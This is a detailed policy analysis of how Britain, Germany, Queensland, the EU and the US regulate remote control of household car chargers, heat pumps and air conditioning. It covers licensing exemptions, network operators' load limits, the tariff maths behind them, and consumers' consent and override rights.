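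A company's size would depend on the combined maximum power of the appliances it controls, whether or not they are running. DESNZ suggested possible thresholds of 1, 5, 10 and 35 MW. It estimated that 1 MW is about 130 car chargers or 260 heat pumps, and 35 MW is about 5,250 chargers or 10,500 heat pumps. If every charger were rated at 7.4 kW, a company would reach 35 MW with about 4,730 chargers.

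Exempting only load controllers would preserve the protections for customers, but it would do little for a start-up that both signs up households and controls their appliances, because the start-up would still need a licence for its contracts. Exempting both roles would help the start-up more but would leave its customers without the licence's protections.

The total also doesn't reflect where the appliances are. DESNZ expects a fault or attack at a small company to have local and short-lived effects. But 135 chargers in one village could add 1 MW to its network, while the same number spread across Britain would go unnoticed. DESNZ considered withholding the exemption from companies with clustered appliances, but decided this would be too complicated for the first phase of the licence. It may instead require exempt companies to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, a government-backed check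 of basic security.

### Three cases at the boundary

The next three cases apply the August texts to arrangements a household might have. The conclusions are an interpretation, not official guidance, so Ofgem or a court could reach different ones.

A supplier that schedules the charging of a commuter's car creates the signal and holds the contract, so it needs a licence for both roles. The consumer-benefit exemption doesn't apply, even if the driver saves a good deal of money, because the supplier trades in the wholesale market. If the supplier pays a software company to write the schedules, that company becomes a load controller, and its contract with the supplier rules out the exemption for it too.

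**A manufacturer's cloud optimiser.** The driver then leaves the supplier's scheme, stays on a time-of-use tariff, and lets the charger's manufacturer schedule the charging from its servers. The manufacturer may send the charger the same command the supplier used to send, but it is exempt until it agrees to let an aggregator sell the chargers' flexibility to NESO.

A manufacturer that also has an energy-trading business is harder to classify. If one company both makes the chargers and trades energy, it loses the exemption even if the trading is unrelated to the chargers. If a separate subsidiary does the trading and has no contract with the manufacturer about the chargers, the manufacturer seems to keep the exemption. A large manufacturer could then avoid the licence by rearranging its subsidiaries, which can't be what DESNZ intends.

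Suppose a household runs a language-model agent on a computer in the house. The agent reads the supplier's published prices and the driver's calendar, then sends the charger a schedule, which is a load control signal. Software can't hold a licence, so the question is whether the householder needs one. Under the draft regulations, an end-user of an appliance is not its load controller. If the final regulations keep that rule, the householder needs no licence. If they don't, the householder could still rely on the consumer-benefit exemption.

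The end-user rule matters most if the household sells its flexibility. A contract with an aggregator would remove the consumer-benefit exemption, so a family with one car could need the same licence as a national supplier unless the end-user rule or a small-company exemption applied. Requiring that licence would be absurd, which is a good reason to keep the rule.

Most people who use such an agent will rent the language model from an AI company. If a program in the house receives the model's answer and turns it into a command, the household has arguably created the signal and used the model as a tool. If the AI company's server commands the charger directly, the company is a load controller. It is also a flexibility service provider if the customer's contract provides for those commands. The company would be exempt on the same terms as the charger manufacturer. A hobbyist who ran the agent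 for the whole street would also need an exemption, because the end-user rule wouldn't cover the neighbours' chargers.

### Large platforms without a licence

The consumer-benefit exemption has no size limit, so an exempt platform could switch as much load as a licensed one, and far more than most. A manufacturer that scheduled as many chargers as British suppliers manage now could also switch up to 2.2 GW, without needing a licence. An aggregator with 140 chargers can switch only about 1 MW, but it needs a licence unless DESNZ decides to exempt small companies.

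DESNZ justifies the exemption by saying that the licence is meant to unlock the wider benefits of flexibility, and that companies serving only their customers provide no direct service to the electricity system. This is a fair reason to spare them the costs of a market they haven't entered, but not to ignore their effect on the grid, which depends on how much demand they shift and how fast. An optimiser that works well could be worse for the grid than a mediocre one, because it may start charging every car in the same cheap half hour.

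Manufacturers will still face some rules. DESNZ plans technical requirements for the smart functions of new chargers, home batteries and electric heating from 31 December 2027, and separate cyber security law may cover the largest platforms. But an exempt platform will not have to carry out the load control check, the licence's main safeguard against commands that are harmless in one home but damaging when sent to 100,000 homes.

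A size limit on the exemption would deal with this. The limit could be 35 MW, for example, the highest figure DESNZ suggested for a small company. A platform above it would have to follow the load controllers' rules even if it served only its own customers, but could remain exempt from the conditions on selling flexibility. This would bring back some of the double regulation that manufacturers complained about, but only for those that control thousands of appliances.

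### The load control check

Condition 10 of the licence requires load controllers to assess how their instructions could affect the appliances they control and the wider electricity system. They must also use data from trusted, validated sources and check it for irregularities.

Suppose a faulty price feed shows electricity at minus £10 per kilowatt-hour for one half hour. A scheduling program would move every available car into that half hour, and if the company had 10,000 cars plugged in, it would switch on 74 MW at once. Two simple checks would catch the mistake. The company could reject prices far outside the recent range, and it could add up the power of all its schedules before sending them.

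Of the 25 organisations that answered DESNZ's question about the condition, 14 agreed with the wording, six disagreed and five took no side. The critics mostly accepted the aim but complained that the phrase "unintended or adverse consequences" could mean almost anything. An already faulty heat pump might break down after an instruction to pause, or a customer might override a schedule and add to the evening peak. A load controller often can't see the state of the appliance or the local network, and critics said it shouldn't be responsible for what it can't see. Several wanted the matter left to the grid's technical codes.

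DESNZ kept the condition but described a narrower duty. Companies must consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but they will not have to prevent every bad outcome or answer for things beyond their reasonable control. DESNZ promised guidance and asked companies what checks they already use.

Companies can comply with this duty, but it is weakest on local overloads. A company that doesn't know which of its chargers share a transformer can't foresee that its schedule will overload that transformer, and it is unclear whether reasonable steps include finding out. Another licence condition requires load controllers to join the codes that govern the national and local networks, and those codes could settle the question. In August 2026, however, DESNZ was still working out how the codes should change to fit load controllers. It has decided to leave the specific requirements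 to the bodies that run the codes.

### Getting a licence

DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the opening date for licence applications. Applications are now due to open in March 2027, if Parliament approves, and companies will need a licence from March 2028.

Some companies feared they would have to stop serving customers if their applications were still pending on that date. Ofgem had originally proposed no safeguard, but it has now decided that a company will receive its licence automatically if Ofgem hasn't dealt with the application within nine months. It encourages companies already in the business to apply within three months of applications opening, which would give each of them a decision or an automatic licence by the deadline.

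Automatic licences weaken the argument for vetting companies before they control people's appliances, because a company that Ofgem had not examined would have the same right to operate as one that it had. The company would still have to meet the licence conditions, and Ofgem says it has enough time to process the applications. But the risk that a company gets a licence without being examined is greatest in the first year, when most existing companies will apply at the same time.

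Electricity suppliers face fewer requirements. A company that already supplies households doesn't have to prove its finances or management again, and Ofgem intends to excuse it from the load control licence's consumer conditions when it offers control as part of a tariff. Ofgem considers the existing supply licence similar enough, although it acknowledges that this licence has no direct equivalent of the condition on leaving a service. Suppliers will still have to meet all the load controllers' duties, and Ofgem can withdraw the concession if problems appear.

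Consumer groups warned that the concession could leave suppliers' customers worse off, and one company outside the supply business called it an unfair advantage. Both have a point, because suppliers manage charging for most of the British homes that have handed over control, so the new consumer conditions will mainly bind their smaller competitors. But requiring suppliers to follow two overlapping rulebooks would be wasteful, particularly as Ofgem is rewriting the supply licence. The concession will be fair only if the supply licence gives drivers the same practical protection.

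Ofgem will recover the cost of running the scheme through network charges, so everyone who pays an electricity bill will contribute. Some respondents objected that people with no flexible appliances would pay for a service they don't use. Ofgem answered that a more secure and flexible grid benefits those people too. It left open charging licence holders more directly as the market grows.

### Europe and the United States

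The British licence mainly governs who may control an appliance, while the corresponding rules in the European Union and the United States deal more with whether a company can sell the resulting change in electricity use.

Under Article 13 of the EU's Directive 2019/944, a household can sign a contract with an aggregator without asking its electricity supplier, and the supplier may not treat it worse for doing so. Article 17 lets aggregators enter electricity markets without other companies' consent, but makes them financially responsible for any imbalances they cause, meaning differences between the electricity they said their customers would use and what they used.

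The supplier can lose money when an aggregator sells electricity that a household has agreed not to use. Suppose the supplier has bought 2 kWh for a household's evening, and an aggregator persuades the household to use only 0.5 kWh and sells the other 1.5 kWh in the market. The supplier has paid for that 1.5 kWh but can't bill the household for it. Article 17 therefore allows countries to require compensation for the supplier, as long as it covers no more than the resulting costs and doesn't keep aggregators out of the market. Compensation close to the full retail price would leave an aggregator with little to earn.

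Countries have applied these rights in different ways, and the EU has been preparing a network code on demand response to make the rules more uniform. It would cover matters such as how aggregators qualify to sell flexibility and how to measure what they deliver. ACER, the agency for the EU's energy regulators, sent its proposal to the European Commission in March 2025. The code becomes binding only when the Commission adopts it.

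In September 2020, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 2222, which requires the operators of regional wholesale markets to admit pools of small resources, including household batteries and car chargers. The operators may not set the minimum size of a pool above 100 kW, which fourteen 7.4 kW chargers are enough to meet. Customers of small utilities can take part only if the local regulator allows it, and states can still stop aggregators from selling their residents' demand response in these markets.

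Order 2222 leaves most consumer protection to the states, but it addresses the local network more directly than the British licence does. The local utility has up to 60 days to review whether an appliance could endanger the network before it joins a pool. Market operators must also have procedures that let the utility override their instructions when the local wires can't safely carry the load.

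## The case for letting network operators limit household load

Under Order 2222, an American utility can intervene only with appliances in a pool that sells to the wholesale market. German network operators have much broader power. Since January 2024, section 14a of the Energy Industry Act has let them turn down almost any large new car charger, heat pump, air conditioner or home battery, and the household can't refuse. In return, operators must connect these appliances even where the network is weak, and the household pays lower network charges.

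### Twenty chargers on one cable

Neighbours share a cable and a transformer with fixed capacities. Take the street whose twenty 7.4 kW chargers can draw 148 kW, and suppose its cable has 100 kW to spare for them. An equal limit on every charger would leave each driver with 5 kW. If only ten drivers volunteer, the other ten draw 74 kW and the volunteers have to share the remaining 26 kW. Each volunteer gets 2.6 kW and charges at about a third of the speed of the others. If too few volunteer and the cable fails, the whole street loses power.

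Volunteers are also hard to rely on in small groups. The number of cars plugged in typically differs from its average by 1% in a pool of 10,000 cars but by 22% in a pool of 20. A voluntary scheme can therefore work well nationally but fall short on one street, especially on the evening before a bank holiday, when more people need a full battery and fewer are willing to wait.

The operator could offer to pay drivers to stop charging at that moment, but at most twenty could accept. If it needed most of them, each could hold out for a high price. Some might plan to charge at the busiest time so they would be paid to stop.

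A guaranteed limit also allows more homes to connect before the network has to be expanded. An operator that planned for every charger running at once could fit thirteen 7.4 kW chargers into 100 kW, or nine of the 11 kW chargers common in Germany. If it could cut each one to 4.2 kW, it could fit 23. In practice, planners assume that some cars will be elsewhere, so they would accept more chargers in every case, but the power to limit still helps. Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility, describes the limits as a bridge until operators can expand their networks, which is slow and expensive and requires skilled workers who are in short supply.

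Limits can work alongside prices. Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2022), wanted flexible appliances to run mainly when renewable power is plentiful and cheap, and proposed limits to handle the higher simultaneous demand this would cause. Appliances would then follow prices on most nights, and the operator would limit them only where a cable couldn't carry the combined load.

### Section 14a, step by step

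The detailed rules are in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). They cover private car chargers, heat pumps (including their backup heaters), room cooling, and batteries while they charge. The rules apply only to appliances that draw more than 4.2 kW, connect to the low-voltage network and entered service after 31 December 2023. Several small heat pumps in one home count together towards the 4.2 kW threshold, as do several air conditioners.

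Most older appliances are exempt from the new rules. Those without an earlier control agreement stay exempt unless the household chooses to join. Those with an agreement move to the new rules by January 2029, except night storage heaters, which keep their old terms until they wear out. A new appliance that cannot be made controllable at reasonable expense is also exempt, but only if it enters service by the end of 2026.

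An operator has both the right and the duty to impose a limit when excessive current or a voltage problem endangers its network. It must establish the need from recent measurements in that part of the network and normally send the order within five minutes of the result. The reduction can't be larger or longer than necessary, and the operator can't discriminate between appliances in the area. Afterwards it must restore power in steps, because if all the chargers on a street returned to full power together, they could overload the same cable again.

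Operators that lack these measurements may use "preventive" limits based on their planning data. These limits can apply for no more than two hours a day and 24 months in any one area. This option ends in December 2028.

Under either kind of limit, each appliance that the operator controls directly can still draw 4.2 kW. Heat pumps and cooling systems above 11 kW can draw 40% of their rated power, so a 15 kW heat pump can draw 6 kW. The limit does not apply to lights, cookers or other ordinary household use.

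The operator may not refuse or delay a connection for lack of network capacity. The consumer federation vzbv welcomed this right to an immediate connection in an open letter (2023). The right matters a good deal to a family whose gas boiler has just failed.

### The discount and the duty

Households can choose how their network charges are reduced. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), Module 1 is a flat discount of €110 to €190 a year, depending on the area. Module 2 cuts the network's charge per kilowatt-hour by 60%, but requires a separate meter for the appliance. If that charge is 10 cents, Module 2 saves €150 a year on a car that uses 2,500 kWh and €300 on a heat pump that uses 5,000 kWh. *Wärmepumpenstrom unter 22 Cent* (2026) attributes heat-pump tariffs below 22 cents per kilowatt-hour to the combination of section 14a, a separate meter and lower network charges.

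Since April 2025, households on Module 1 have been able to add Module 3, under which network charges vary by time of day. The varying charges give a household energy agent a reason to avoid busy hours before any limit becomes necessary.

The household cannot decline or override the limits. The duty to accept them applies even if the local network has plenty of spare capacity, the household has contributed to the cost of its connection, or an aggregator already sells its flexibility. When a company's schedule conflicts with the operator's limit, the limit takes precedence. If a supplier tells a car to charge at 7.4 kW to use cheap wind power and the operator's limit is 4.2 kW, the charger must drop to 4.2 kW, but if the supplier tells the car to stop charging, the charger can stay off.

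The only legal way to stay outside the rules is to install a smaller appliance. A 3.7 kW charger falls below the threshold and would give the commuter's car its 15 kWh in about four hours. But the household would then be limited to 3.7 kW all the time, rather than occasionally to 4.2 kW, and would lose the discount.

### What 4.2 kW does to the night's charging

At 4.2 kW, the 15 kWh takes about 3.6 hours instead of two. If the operator applies the limit from 18:00, when the driver plugs in, until charging ends, the car is ready by about 21:35. If the limit ends at 20:00, the car takes 8.4 kWh by then and the other 6.6 kWh at full power, finishing at about 20:54. The driver doesn't leave until 07:00, so does not notice either delay.

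The limit could still cost the household money. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kWh between 01:00 and 03:00 and 25 cents at other times, and the operator limits the charger during those two hours. The car takes 8.4 kWh at the lower price instead of 14.8 kWh, and buying the other 6.4 kWh at the higher price adds 96 cents to the bill. Even the smallest annual discount, €110, would cover 114 such nights.

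The limit matters more to a driver who comes home at 18:00 and needs 28 kWh for a long trip at 22:00. At full power, the car would be ready about 15 minutes early. Under a limit that lasts all evening, it would get only 16.8 kWh, which is 11.2 kWh (roughly 37 miles) short. The driver could leave later or stop at a rapid charger on the way. Either could be a serious problem for a care worker on call, and the rules provide no emergency button like the one in the Octopus app.

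Heating is a harder case because cold weather raises everyone's demand at the same time. A badly insulated house might have a heat pump that draws 3 kW and produces 7.5 kW of heat, with a 6 kW electric backup heater that also runs on the coldest evenings. Together they produce 13.5 kW of heat. A 4.2 kW limit leaves 1.2 kW for the backup heater, so total heat falls to 8.7 kW. A solid building might stay fairly comfortable for two hours under this limit, but a draughty one would cool noticeably. The rules set no maximum duration for a limit based on measurements.

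In a 2022 study for vzbv, the consultancy Consentec supported limits for real emergencies but objected that the regulator's first proposal did not cap their daily use. The final rules cap daily use only for preventive limits. Leaving emergency limits uncapped was a mistake, at least for heating, because the household has no say in how long the limit lasts.

### Letting the household choose which appliance gives way

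A household with more than one of these appliances can ask the operator for a single limit on all of them together. An energy management system, which may be a household energy agent, then divides the power. If no heat pump or cooling system above 11 kW is involved, the minimum the operator must allow is:

*P* = 4.2 kW + (*n* − 1) × *g* × 4.2 kW

Here *n* is the number of appliances and *g* is a factor that falls as *n* rises, because large appliances rarely all need full power at the same moment.

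| Appliances | Factor *g* | Minimum with one shared limit | Total of separate minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 7.56 kW | 8.4 kW |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.5 kW | 12.6 kW |
| 4 | 0.70 | 13.0 kW | 16.8 kW |

The shared limit is lower in total than the separate limits but usually more useful. Under separate limits, a car can't charge faster than 4.2 kW even when the heat pump is off. With a shared limit of 7.56 kW, the agent can run the heat pump at 3 kW and give the car 4.56 kW. If the driver has to leave at 22:00 and the house is warm, the agent can pause the heat pump and charge the car at the full 7.4 kW.

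The agent can use the same optimisation as on an ordinary night, with the added condition that the car and heat pump together take no more than 3.78 kWh from the grid in each half hour under the limit. It also needs information about how much each delay would bother the household. A car with eleven spare hours should normally wait if the house is getting cold, but the driver's long trip means the car should go first. The operator doesn't need to know about the trip or the cooling house. It sends only the limit, called a constraint in British terminology, and the household's own software chooses which appliance to delay.

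Electricity produced at home doesn't count towards the limit if the household uses an energy management system. With 3 kW from a home battery, the two appliances could use up to 10.56 kW, enough for both to run normally. *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, from the German technical body VDE FNN, treats the shared limit's ability to account for a household's own generation as an advantage over direct control, which ignores it.

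However, few homes have an energy management system, so many households will get the cruder version of the limit. A household that can afford solar panels, a battery and software to coordinate them may barely notice a limit that slows its neighbour's charger.

### How often operators have used limits

Operators seem to have rarely limited household load at first. Fraunhofer CINES's *Die Zukunft von § 14a EnWG* (2025), a summary of a workshop on the rules, reports that participants thought in 2024 that operators had hardly needed to limit load to prevent overloads.

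Since March 2025, operators have had to publish monthly figures by postcode showing how many appliances they limited, by how much on average, and for how long in total. But the *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2025), the annual report by Germany's energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) and competition authority (Bundeskartellamt), gives no national total in its chapter on these appliances. The evidence that limits are rare therefore comes mainly from the judgement from 2024, and it is unclear how often operators limited appliances across Germany in 2025 and 2026.

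The report does count the households that receive the discounts, listing 239,825 connections on Module 1 and 25,049 on Module 2. More than half of the Module 1 connections have a battery, and nearly nine in ten of those on Module 2 have a heat pump.

Operators may also have used few limits because they lacked the equipment. ntv's *Deutschland hat jetzt mehr als drei Millionen Smart Meter* (2026) reported in September that Germany had passed three million smart meters. Jendrischik's *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026) puts this at only 5.9% of all meters and counts 41 network operators that had installed none.

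The regulator normally considers an operator's measurements good enough if they include minute-by-minute data from 15% of the connections in an area, or from 7% if the operator also measures the transformer's output. The average share of connections with smart meters is below both thresholds. Some areas will still qualify because the meters are spread unevenly, but many operators probably can't yet detect overloads well enough to use the main form of the power. Low use so far is therefore weak evidence that limits will stay rare once there are more electric cars, heat pumps and meters.

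### Queensland's rewards and requirements

Queensland has long experience of remote control because air conditioning drives its summer peaks. Under a scheme called PeakSmart, its network companies, Energex and Ergon Energy, have paid households up to A$400 to install an air conditioner that responds to a signal sent through the power lines. During a peak, the signal reduces the unit's cooling power but doesn't switch it off. Unlike Germany's compulsory scheme, which gives households a discount every year, PeakSmart is voluntary and pays them when they install the equipment.

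Queensland households can also put an appliance on a cheaper "controlled load" tariff, which lets the network switch off its supply completely for part of the day. One version, Tariff 33, guarantees power for at least 18 hours a day. That would suit the commuter, whose car is plugged in for thirteen hours and needs two hours of charging. Even if all six hours without power fell while the car was plugged in, it would still have seven hours in which to charge.

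Car chargers face stricter rules than air conditioners. Queensland's connection rules have required single-phase chargers above 20 amps, or about 4.6 kW, to be manageable by the network, for example through a controlled-load tariff. This threshold is close to Germany's 4.2 kW, and households can again avoid the requirement by installing a smaller charger. Germany guarantees a minimum level of power at all times, while Queensland's Tariff 33 guarantees a minimum number of hours. A driver who needs to charge soon is better off with 4.2 kW than with no power, but one who charges overnight may prefer Tariff 33's cheaper electricity.

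### Limits on solar export

The best-known compulsory controls in Australia apply to solar panels. Since September 2020, South Australia has required that new rooftop systems can be disconnected remotely, and it first disconnected systems this way in March 2021. Since February 2023, Queensland has required new solar systems with inverters of 10 kVA or more to have a device that lets the network operator switch them off in an emergency.

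These rules address the opposite problem from section 14a, which limits demand when homes draw too much power. They limit exports on mild, sunny days when homes feed in more power than the grid can use or the local wires can carry. Limiting car chargers at those times would make the problem worse. An export limit costs the household some income, but the house stays warm and the car can still charge.

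Germany regulates a household's consumption and the power it feeds into the grid separately. Section 14a covers only consumption, so it applies to a battery while it charges but not while it discharges. Other laws govern what solar panels feed in. VDE FNN wants operators to consider both at the home's grid connection, because only the net flow there affects the network. It therefore sees no technical need to control the panels themselves in systems up to 100 kW, unless control at the connection point is impossible. With control at that point, the household could use surplus solar power to heat water or charge the car instead of switching off the panels.

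### Consent, new cables and who pays

The most obvious complaint about section 14a is that households don't really consent. A family that needs a heat pump can choose between discounts and types of limit, but it can't refuse a limit altogether. The German science news service idw reports from the same workshop that consumers see such interference with their freedom of choice as a problem.

Supporters can answer that nobody ever had a right to unlimited power from a shared cable. Every home has a main fuse, and before 2024 the operator could delay or refuse the connection. A driver who insists on 7.4 kW when the cable is full also takes capacity from neighbours who haven't consented. This is a good argument for a limit in an emergency. It is less convincing where the network has spare capacity, because the household accepts the duty without any present benefit to its neighbours, though that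 capacity may run out later.

Operators might also use limits to put off building stronger networks. The discount stays the same whether the operator limits a charger once a year or every evening, so each additional limit costs the operator almost nothing. The Bundesnetzagentur requires operators that expect to need further limits to include that need in their expansion plans and look for a remedy without delay. They must also publish what they are doing to reduce the limits and when they will finish the work.

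Marc Salevic, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, notes that this safeguard has a weakness because the underlying legal duty to expand the network applies only as far as is economically feasible. Publication may embarrass an operator, but it doesn't compensate the household. Operators would have a stronger reason to build if they had to compensate households for every hour of limited load beyond a fixed number per year.

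The limits fall unevenly on households. They apply to new car chargers and heat pumps, but an identical charger installed in December 2023 is permanently exempt if it had no earlier control agreement. Electric instantaneous water heaters, which are common in German flats and can draw around 20 kW, aren't covered. The regulator singled out the newer types of appliance because they tend to draw power at the same time. That distinction is reasonable, because cars can charge together for hours while a water heater runs for minutes. The exemption for older chargers is harder to defend on technical grounds, though changing the terms for people who had already bought their equipment would also have been unfair.

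The discount may more than make up for the burden, but other customers would then have reason to complain. Operators collect a regulated amount of revenue, so a discount for some homes generally raises charges for the rest. At €110 to €190 each, the 239,825 Module 1 discounts cost between €26 million and €46 million a year, or less than €1 for each of Germany's roughly 50 million meters. If ten million homes received the discount, the cost would rise to between €22 and €38 per meter a year. Tenants without an electric car or heat pump would then be paying a noticeable sum towards their neighbours' discounts, and they would need some assurance that the limits had saved at least that much on new cables.

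## The case for putting household consent first

Supporters of household consent object to limits, like Germany's, that a household can't refuse. They think a company or network operator may run an appliance only as long as the household lets it, and that the household's right to take back control at any time comes before the needs of the grid.

One reason to put household consent first is that outsiders can't see what is happening in a home. A company's software may calculate that a heat pump can safely pause for an hour, but it has no data on whether a child there has a fever. No contract could list every such situation in advance, but an override lets the household reverse the software's decision in any of them without giving a reason.

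The other, practical reason is that a scheme that depends on volunteers needs their trust. Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises consumers and represents them in energy policy, told DESNZ that people need to know when and why their appliances behave differently, and must be able to override automated functions. But in its response on the load control licence, the charity supported the licence partly because automation can lower bills without making people rearrange their days.

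Australian evidence suggests that many people do not trust network companies to control their electricity use. Van Hummel, Russell-Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Power to Energy Networks*, surveyed 612 people in September 2023, about half in rural New South Wales. About 38% would not let a network company control any of their electricity use, and roughly a quarter would not even let it see their consumption. Hot water systems and air conditioners were the most acceptable appliances to control, at 40%. Respondents trusted the networks' competence more than their honesty, and had the least confidence that the networks would listen to their concerns.

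The rural half of the sample was older and poorer than the general population, so 38% is not a national figure. Survey answers are also a weak guide to what people do when a company offers them money. But the people who thought the networks were honest and the benefits were fairly shared were the most likely to say they would join. A scheme that engineers consider safe could still fail because people suspect its operator's motives.

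### Agreeing once to many decisions

A household that lets a company control its car charger agrees to hundreds of future decisions, unlike a patient who consents to a single operation that a doctor has described beforehand. The company may reschedule charging at two in the morning, and asking for approval each time would defeat the purpose of automation, so the household can only consent to the limits within which the company decides.

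That consent is informed if the household knows what the company will use its control for, what limits apply to that control, how the company will report its actions, what it pays and how long the arrangement lasts. Under British rules, some of these points will be "principal terms", which a licensed company must make clear before and after the customer signs. The table applies these points to the commuter whose car needs 15 kWh by seven in the morning.

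| Part of the agreement | What the commuter might accept | British rule for licensed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Charging when wholesale power is cheap | General duty to be transparent |
| Limits | 15 kWh by 07:00, and no power taken out of the battery | General duty to be transparent |
| Notice | A message in the app when the plan changes | General duty to be transparent |
| Override | Charging at once, at the day rate | The appliance must allow it |
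| Reward | A lower price per kWh | Principal term, but without an amount |
| Duration and exit | A rolling contract with two weeks' notice | Principal term |
| Other providers | One provider at a time | Principal term |

A household's consent also shouldn't cover later changes that go beyond what it agreed to. Suppose that after a year the company starts taking power from the car's battery in the early evening and selling it. The driver agreed only to wait for a charge, but may now come out at eight to find the battery emptier than before. The company should have to ask again, and silence shouldn't count as a yes. New forecasting software that keeps to the same limits needs no new consent, and people who had to approve every update would soon stop reading the requests.

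The draft British licence does not explicitly require companies to ask households for consent again. General consumer law restricts contract terms that let a business change its service at will, and the regulator expects companies to keep checking that a service suits each customer. But these checks mainly concern changes in the household, such as a new illness, and might not catch a change in how the company uses the battery.

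### Thermostats in Texas and Colorado

In mid-June 2021, four months after the winter storm, the Texas grid operator asked people to save electricity because too many power stations were out of service in hot weather. The Houston television station KHOU reported that a mother and her children in the suburb of Deer Park woke up sweating from an afternoon nap in a house that had reached 78°F (about 26°C). A company had turned up their thermostat remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event". The father was worried about their three-month-old daughter.

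The thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier and was part of a scheme called Smart Savers Texas. Its operator, EnergyHub, could raise the temperature setting by up to four degrees Fahrenheit (about two degrees Celsius) when demand was high. Participants got an entry in a prize draw in return. EnergyHub answered the complaints by saying that everyone had actively agreed to the terms and could opt out of any event. That may well be true, but an opt-out is little use to people who are asleep and don't remember joining.

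The father took the thermostat out of the scheme as soon as he found out about it. Two years later, Texas passed Senate Bill 1699, which required the state's utility commission to set goals for reducing household demand. The law also required the resulting programme to avoid affecting the critical needs of vulnerable people.

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), about 22,000 Colorado customers of the utility Xcel Energy found that they could not change their thermostats for several hours. One told the television station Denver7 that an "energy emergency" message had appeared and the thermostat had stayed locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Others reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

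These customers had joined AC Rewards, a scheme that paid $100 for signing up and $25 a year after that. They could normally override an event, and Xcel had not blocked overrides before in the scheme's six years. Xcel defended the lockout, saying that the scheme was voluntary and that members had agreed to give up some control in return for the money. It blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with heavy use of air conditioning, and it kept the scheme going.

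A hot living room was a smaller harm than cutting off power to whole districts, if that was the alternative. But an emergency lock is the part of such an agreement that matters most to the household, and customers who had overridden every earlier event had good reason to think they always could. Xcel needed to make the emergency lock as prominent as the $100.

### Fairness, suitability and exit in Britain

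Britain's consumer rules for these services are in the *Standard conditions of Load Control Licence*, a December 2025 draft from the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, Ofgem's governing body. The rules bind the company that holds the contract with the household. DESNZ made only small changes to them in August 2026.

Condition 11 requires a company to treat each customer fairly. The company must give complete information in plain language so that the customer can make an informed choice, and it must correct its mistakes promptly. It must also try to identify customers in vulnerable situations and take those situations into account. The draft excludes the size of the reward from this duty, so a company may pay very little for control of a heat pump as long as it is open about the amount.

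Under condition 12, a company may recommend only services that fit the customer's characteristics or preferences, and may not use high-pressure selling. It must also make five principal terms clear: the charges, the length of the contract, the right to end it, the rewards, and what happens if the customer wants to sign the appliance up with someone else. One respondent objected that companies can't commit to a reward when their own revenue is uncertain. DESNZ accepted this and now requires only "the nature of any Rewards", so a company can tell a household that it will get a credit on its bill without saying whether to expect £1 or £20.

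Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) partly fills the gap by encouraging companies to publish estimates for different homes. In its made-up example, someone in a small flat who spends £50 a month on electric heating saves £1 a month by accepting changes to the heating on one day a week, and £3 by accepting them most or all of the time. Someone in a large house who spends £300 saves between £6 and £18. The flat's occupant might see these figures and sensibly decide that £3 isn't worth the bother.

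Under Condition 13, the contract must set out the steps for leaving, which should not be too onerous, and the notice period must not be unreasonably long. The company may not unduly prevent or delay a move to another provider. Condition 14 limits any exit fee to the company's direct loss. If a company supplies a £600 charger that the customer pays off over three years, it could ask someone who leaves after one year for the remaining £400, but could not add a penalty.

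The guidance separates what companies "must" do from what they "should" do, and they must get explicit permission before they control an appliance rather than assume that customers are willing. But Ofgem describes the guidance as advisory and only the licence as enforceable. The draft licence requires companies to take the guidance into account, and a company that enrolled its customers by default would probably breach the general duty of fairness. Ofgem would still have to argue that default enrolment was a breach, which it could avoid if the licence itself required explicit permission.

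### The right to override

The guidance is less strict about overrides. Companies only "should" offer one, explain how it works and make sure customers can rely on it. *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft on which DESNZ consulted until February 2026, would require manufacturers to let the "end-user" override any outside control of new chargers, home batteries and most electric heating. This would apply even if the appliance came with a contract that gives a company control.

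The draft has other protections for people who want to manage the appliance themselves. When someone first uses a charger or battery, it has to propose hours outside the draft's peak periods (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays), but the user can reject or change them. An appliance that loses its internet connection must still be able to charge the car or heat the house. The charger rules would take effect six months after the regulations are made, and the override for heating and batteries would take effect at the end of 2027.

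The draft regulations cover only appliances that come onto the market after they take effect, and they exclude air-to-air heat pumps, the type most like an air conditioner. A British company could therefore lock its customers' air conditioning on a hot afternoon, as Xcel did, without breaking the rules. The draft also does not require overrides to be free. A manufacturer has to provide the button, but the company that holds the contract can charge the household for pressing it.

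### Why override, notice and privacy are not principal terms

Twenty organisations told DESNZ whether the list of principal terms should be longer. Eight said yes, and their suggestions included the right to override, how and when customers would hear about each event, and a summary of how the company uses customers' data. Eleven said no, mainly because they thought a long list would make the important points harder to notice.

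DESNZ added nothing, and on overrides it pointed to the appliance regulations and Ofgem's guidance. It argued that a more prescriptive rule could make service providers oversee a function that belongs to the manufacturer. That is a good reason not to hold a provider responsible for a faulty override button on another company's heat pump, but the provider can still tell its customers that the button exists and what pressing it will cost them, without controlling how it works. Ofgem suggests that companies consider whether overriding would lead to financial penalties. Whether there is a penalty matters as much to most households as the length of the contract, and including it would add one line to the list.

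DESNZ said that the duty to be transparent already covers how companies communicate, but this leaves open when they should give notice. The Deer Park family got an alert on a phone, but it didn't help because they were asleep while the house warmed up. If they had been told the evening before, they could have opted out. For car charging, where a delay rarely matters before morning, a message afterwards is usually enough.

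DESNZ decided in 2025 to leave privacy to the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, because most respondents considered it well tested in the energy market. The law gives people a right to see their data and restricts what companies can do with it. But a company can use personal data without consent if it needs the data to carry out a contract with the customer. A driver who agrees to managed charging may therefore not have had a separate choice about the record of when the car comes and goes. Complaints about misuse of that record go to the Information Commissioner, while complaints about an empty battery go to the Energy Ombudsman.

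A short statement of which data the company collects and who receives it would help people who never open a privacy policy. It is sensible to avoid two sets of privacy rules, but the statement would not create a second set.
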